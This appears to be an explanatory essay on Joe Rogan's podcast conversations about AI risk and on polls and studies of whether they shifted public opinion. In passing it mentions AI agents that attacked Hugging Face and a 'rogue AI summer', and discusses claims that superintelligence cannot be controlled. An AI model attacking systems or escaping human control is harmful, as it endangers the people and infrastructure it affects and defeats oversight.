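NonZero Newsletter calls Andreessen's essays works of "sweeping assertion" but grants that they have been influential, particularly among "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. When he returned to Rogan's show in May 2026, his view had changed little. His firm's summary, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), says he expects the long-term impact of AI to be overwhelmingly positive despite public fear of automation and surveillance. He described AI more as a layer that adds to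 people's thinking than as a replacement for them. That sounds like the third layer of the brain Musk described in 2018, though Musk's version involved an implant.

A month earlier he had made a more interesting argument on another programme, which his firm, a16z, republished as *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). He said that both utopians and doomers (a dismissive name for people who think AI may destroy humanity) expect change to come too fast, because eight billion people and their institutions are messy and slow to adapt. This is a better objection than the toaster comparison because he concedes that the technology may be very powerful. It works best for the economy, where a hospital or a school has to decide to use AI. It is less reassuring about systems that act without anyone adopting them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did two months after the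 Rogan episode.

Calf Kicker's *Billionaire AI Investor Struggles To Name Any Benefits Of AI*, a hostile account of the May episode, says that nearly two hours passed before the conversation turned to AI itself. Andreessen had begun with Flock, a system that recognises vehicles and their licence plates, which he called "one of our companies". In 2023 he had warned Rogan about China's skill with AI security cameras. Flock may well solve crimes, and a police force that answers to courts and voters is different from one that does not. The difference is in the laws and institutions around the cameras, which are a form of regulation.

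### Altman, Musk and the critics of Silicon Valley

Guests on three more episodes in late 2023 offered other views. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came on in October. He told Rogan that he expected AI to be great on balance but not in every respect, and that people would lose some jobs and parts of their way of life.

Altman was a natural candidate for Andreessen's bootlegger. In May he had asked the Senate to license the most powerful models, one of which his company made. But that month he also signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is hard to explain as self-promotion. He had said that rules should apply only above a high threshold of capability and should leave alone small companies and open-source developers below it. Such a rule would avoid much of the harm Andreessen predicted, if legislators kept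 the threshold high. On the show, Altman spoke as someone who took the danger seriously and was building the technology anyway. Andreessen's scheme of sincere Baptists and cynical bootleggers has no obvious place for someone who may be both.

Musk returned on 31 October, just before attending the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He was less fatalistic than in 2018 and now called a good outcome the most likely one, though not guaranteed. In 2018 he had thought the most likely danger was people using AI against each other, but now he worried that developers would make an AI "accidentally anti-human". He said some environmentalists think the world would be better off without people, and that an AI that absorbed their values might act on them.

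Musk offered no evidence that any company was training such a system, and few environmentalists want humanity to die out. His general mechanism is more plausible than his example, because developers do pass on values they did not deliberately choose, through the text they train a model on and the answers they reward. An AI could learn something harmful this way without coming alive, so Andreessen's main objection does not rule out Musk's worry. Musk again had a product to sell. He had founded an AI company, xAI, that year, and he presented it as a more truthful alternative to the laboratories he was criticising.

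Tristan Harris (no relation to Sam Harris) and Aza Raskin appeared together in December. They run the Center for Humane Technology, which criticises the way technology companies compete for people's attention. They argued that social networks had made teenagers anxious and politics angrier without anyone intending it, because each company had to keep people scrolling or lose them to its competitors. They saw AI companies in the same position, releasing systems before they understood them because a competitor would otherwise release theirs first.

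This is the best reply any guest of 2023 made to Andreessen's point that people own and control AI. Harris and Raskin could accept the point and still be alarmed, because the owners are in a race that none can safely quit on its own. Andreessen's warning that China will not wait gives each of them another reason to continue. The comparison with social media is imperfect. Researchers still dispute how much harm the networks did, and a company whose AI fails badly in public may lose customers, whereas an addictive app would gain them.

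## What is known about the effect on public opinion

Nobody appears to have published a study showing that these episodes changed what people believe about AI, or even a poll comparing the views of Rogan's listeners on AI with anyone else's. Such a study would have to find a change among his listeners that other people did not share. The existing evidence is indirect, because each piece of it is about either Rogan or AI but not both.

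A simple poll of listeners would not show whether the podcast changed their views on AI. A 2025 survey about the right to protest illustrates the problem. Semafor reports a Gallup analysis of the survey, which found that four in ten people who listen to Rogan and other influencers on the right strongly supported letting citizens with "radical views" protest peacefully, compared with 28% of Republicans overall. The hosts may have persuaded these listeners, or people who already thought this way may prefer such hosts.

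### Can the show persuade anyone?

Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2026), in *The Joe Rogan Effect*, got around this problem by using Rogan's work as a UFC commentator. When the UFC holds an event in a city, local interest in Rogan rises. In data that tracked what people watched and listened to, the chance that a young man nearby consumed Rogan's content on a given day rose by about half a percentage point after an event, relative to women and older men.

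The researchers then looked at who voted in party primaries over the next two years. In elections where Rogan favoured Donald Trump, UFC events widened the gap between young men and young women in Republican voting by about 2.5 percentage points, relative to the gap among older people. In elections where he favoured Bernie Sanders, the events narrowed it by about 1.5 points. Boxing matches and NASCAR races had no such effect.

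The reversal is the convincing part, because if the fights simply made young men more conservative, they should have done so in the Sanders years too. However, the tracking data start only in 2022, so the link to Rogan in those earlier years rests on Google searches. The design also compares younger men with older men, so it would miss any effect common to both groups. This is a large gap, because men aged 28 and under account for only about 15% of the hours people spend on Rogan's content.

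So the show can probably influence some of its audience. But in those elections Rogan himself repeatedly praised a candidate, whereas his listeners heard about AI in a handful of episodes over five years, from guests who contradicted one another.

A host who seldom talks politics may still be persuasive when he does. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded online creators from August to December 2024. The most effective encouragement was a regular quiz that paid $20 for correct answers about the creators' videos. Compared with people who followed non-political creators, those who took the quizzes moved left on policy by about 0.1 standard deviations. That shift would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th.

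In the experiment, creators who mostly avoided politics affected policy views about as much as full-time political creators did, even though they made far fewer political videos, and their followers found them more trustworthy. Rogan also mostly avoids politics, since Ash and colleagues found a political slant in fewer than one in ten passages of his show. However, the creators in the experiment mostly made short videos, and AI was not among their main subjects.

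The nearest thing to a test of long conversation about AI is a study of a public event at Harvard University. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) found that attendees' views of the danger shifted and that they became more confident in them. The shift was clearest among newcomers to the topic. This gives some support to the idea that Musk or Bostrom could have changed minds, but people who choose to attend a talk about extinction are unlike Rogan's listeners. Soares works for MIRI, which has long warned of the danger.

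### How many people think of AI unprompted

Spontaneous awareness is the share of survey respondents who name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make such risks better known, has measured it since 2022. The Observatory asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Answers such as "robots" or "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not.

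The share of the US public aware of existential risk from AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The latest survey had about 300 respondents, all US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The post describes the method as rough and the 34% as not very meaningful by itself, and says that some respondents do not take the question seriously.

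With 300 respondents, the 34% figure has a margin of sampling error of about five percentage points either way. The rise from 24% is probably real, but the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise. Prolific's users are also unrepresentative. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, pointed out in 2023 that they were unusually educated and liberal, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Trump. Without reweighting, such a sample is poorly suited to detecting the influence of a podcast whose regular news audience leans Republican.

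The 7% figure comes from four years after Musk's episode and three after Bostrom's. Very few Americans named AI when asked what might end humanity, which limits how large a lasting effect on the whole public could have been. The effect on listeners could have been larger. If one adult in ten had heard Musk, and one in five of those named AI four years later only because of it, the national figure would rise by two percentage points, which a survey of 300 people could not reliably detect. The Observatory also did not ask its question before 2018, so there is no earlier figure to compare with.

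The question can also miss people who worry about AI. Someone could have come away from Musk's episode worried about AI weapons and still have listed nuclear war, an asteroid and a pandemic. When the Existential Risk Observatory published its December 2025 result, a reader raised a similar objection, that people may know the argument about AI but consider other disasters more likely. The author agreed but doubted that this made much difference, because few other causes of extinction worry many people.

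The later rises have more obvious explanations than a podcast. ChatGPT came out just before the first survey, and by April 2023 at least 80% of respondents had heard of it. The author guesses that the jump in 2026 came from faster progress in AI and from the "rogue AI summer" and its press coverage. Both explanations fit the dates, but neither has been tested. Rogan's AI episodes of 2023 all fell between the surveys of April 2023 and April 2024, when awareness hardly changed. There is therefore no sign that Andreessen eased the public's fears or that Musk and Tristan Harris added to them, although opposite effects could have cancelled out.

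In April 2023, just before those episodes, Rethink Priorities ran a larger poll of 2,444 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. (The Observatory's 12% that month is higher partly because its respondents could name three causes.) In daily life, 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Yet 51% supported a pause on some AI research, with 25% opposed, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI. Evidently, many people who wanted regulation were not very worried about extinction.

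In the poll, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI as the likeliest cause of extinction, and men were more likely to choose it than women. Democrats chose climate change far more often, which left more Republicans to choose something else. So although one would expect this pattern if Rogan had frightened his audience, the podcast isn't needed to explain it.

Americans have since become more pessimistic about nearer dangers as well. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, found that they were using AI more and liking it less, and that seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Awareness of extinction risk may also do little by itself to mobilise people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns centred on this risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because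 people avoid thinking about death.

### What a single news item does

People change their answers after seeing a report about AI risk. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory divided 350 Americans into seven groups of 50 and gave each group one article or video. Participants listed likely causes of extinction before and after. The researchers counted a person's awareness as increased if AI was new to the second list or ranked higher on it than before.

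By this measure, awareness increased in 52% of the group that saw an item from The Economist and in about 30% of each of the two groups that saw one from Fox News. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. An earlier test of ten items on 500 American and Dutch participants had similar results. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) reports that the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% in that test. One of the items was a YouTube video of Musk's warnings.

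These effects are probably larger than they would be in ordinary life. Every participant saw an item, so there was no comparison group. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone and is then asked the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers have in mind. The scoring also counted increases in awareness but ignored decreases. The researchers measured only the immediate effect, not what people remembered years later, which is the interesting question about Musk's episode.

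Neither test included a podcast episode, and the Observatory listed podcasts among the formats that future research should cover. Longer articles tended to have more effect, as did longer videos, though the tendency was weaker. Extending this to a three-hour conversation in which AI is one of several subjects would be a guess.

The finding about trust is more relevant to Rogan. Items from outlets that participants trusted generally worked better. Over 80% expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups, though the gap may partly reflect the shortage of conservatives in a sample drawn from Prolific. Opinions of Rogan are divided too. The Independent's *Americans still have an insane amount of trust in Joe Rogan* reports an Emerson College poll of 1,000 people in which 32% had a favourable view of him. A warning on his show would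 probably be more persuasive to his own audience than to a random sample of Americans, which is another reason surveys of the whole public might miss the effect.

### Recruits to effective altruism

Members of one group, the effective altruism movement, have said which podcast first introduced them to it. The movement's members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and reducing AI risk is one of its main causes. More than 3,500 people answered its 2022 survey. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, reports that among respondents who first heard of the movement through a podcast, Sam Harris's show made up 62.6% of the podcasts named, or about 145 people.

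Moss reports in *EA Survey 2019* that, of 115 comments about podcasts, 59% mentioned Harris and 3% (three or four comments) mentioned Rogan, although Rogan's podcast was the most popular in the country. Harris had championed the ideas of effective altruism, and his listeners may have been more receptive to them.

Even the Harris figure is weak evidence about AI. In 2019, 63% of the comments mentioned Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement and had been a guest on both shows to discuss doing good effectively. A listener who joined after hearing him may have cared mainly about malaria rather than AI. The surveys measure recruitment to a small movement, and millions of people could have become more worried about AI without joining it.

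### Rogan's own views

Rogan's opinions are easier to follow than his audience's. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax bill that would have banned states and localities from regulating AI for ten years (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*). Supporters of the ban said that differing state laws would hold back innovation and help China. Andreessen had made a similar argument on the show in 2023.

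*Joe Rogan on AI Safety* (Michael_2358, 2025), a post on an effective altruism forum, reports that in an episode that June Rogan was "astonished and appalled" by the clause banning AI rules. The writer had been under the impression that Rogan agreed with Andreessen about regulation. The writer also suspected that Trump's supporters in venture capital, including Andreessen, had got the clause into the bill, and was surprised that Rogan did not make the connection. In 2018 Rogan had told Musk that he wanted him, not the government, to handle AI. Opposing a ban on rules does not necessarily mean wanting rules, but it is a clear change from what he said in 2018.

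Congress passed the bill without the ban, but opposition was already too broad to credit Rogan with the result. Poynter (2025) describes an outcry from both parties after the House vote on 22 May and objections from hundreds of state leaders. Theo Von, another popular podcaster, called the provision "really sketchy" in an interview with Vice President JD Vance on 7 June (Media Matters, *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill*). Vance replied that he did not expect it to survive.

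In July 2025 Rogan interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Rogan began by saying that what people told him about AI depended on how much money they had in it. He said that when they claim they can control it, he feels he is "being gaslit", according to the transcript in Speak's *#2345*. He named Andreessen among those who had told him that talk of the danger was fearmongering. He said he had tried hard to believe the optimists, but their reassurance "doesn't resonate".

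Yampolskiy's main argument was that software is never perfectly safe. He said that a system that makes a billion decisions a minute, with one mistake per billion, will go badly wrong within ten minutes. This shows that mistakes will happen, but not that any of them will be fatal or irreparable, and most errors in existing software are neither. His argument also requires that people get no second chance with a superintelligence, which he asserted, as Musk had. He also told Rogan that all the leaders of AI companies are on record as saying the technology will kill us. That exaggerates even Sam Altman's position, and Rogan did not challenge it.

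Andreessen did not reassure Rogan for long, if at all. It is harder to say that the other guests changed his mind, because he was already afraid of AI before Musk first came on the show. But by 2025 he had become more suspicious of the people who told him not to worry.

Later in the same interview, the conversation turned to the simulation argument. Rogan asked whether the technology for such a simulation might not have been invented yet. He had raised this objection with Musk in 2018 and Bostrom in 2019, and he still found it convincing six years after Bostrom spent much of an episode trying to answer it.
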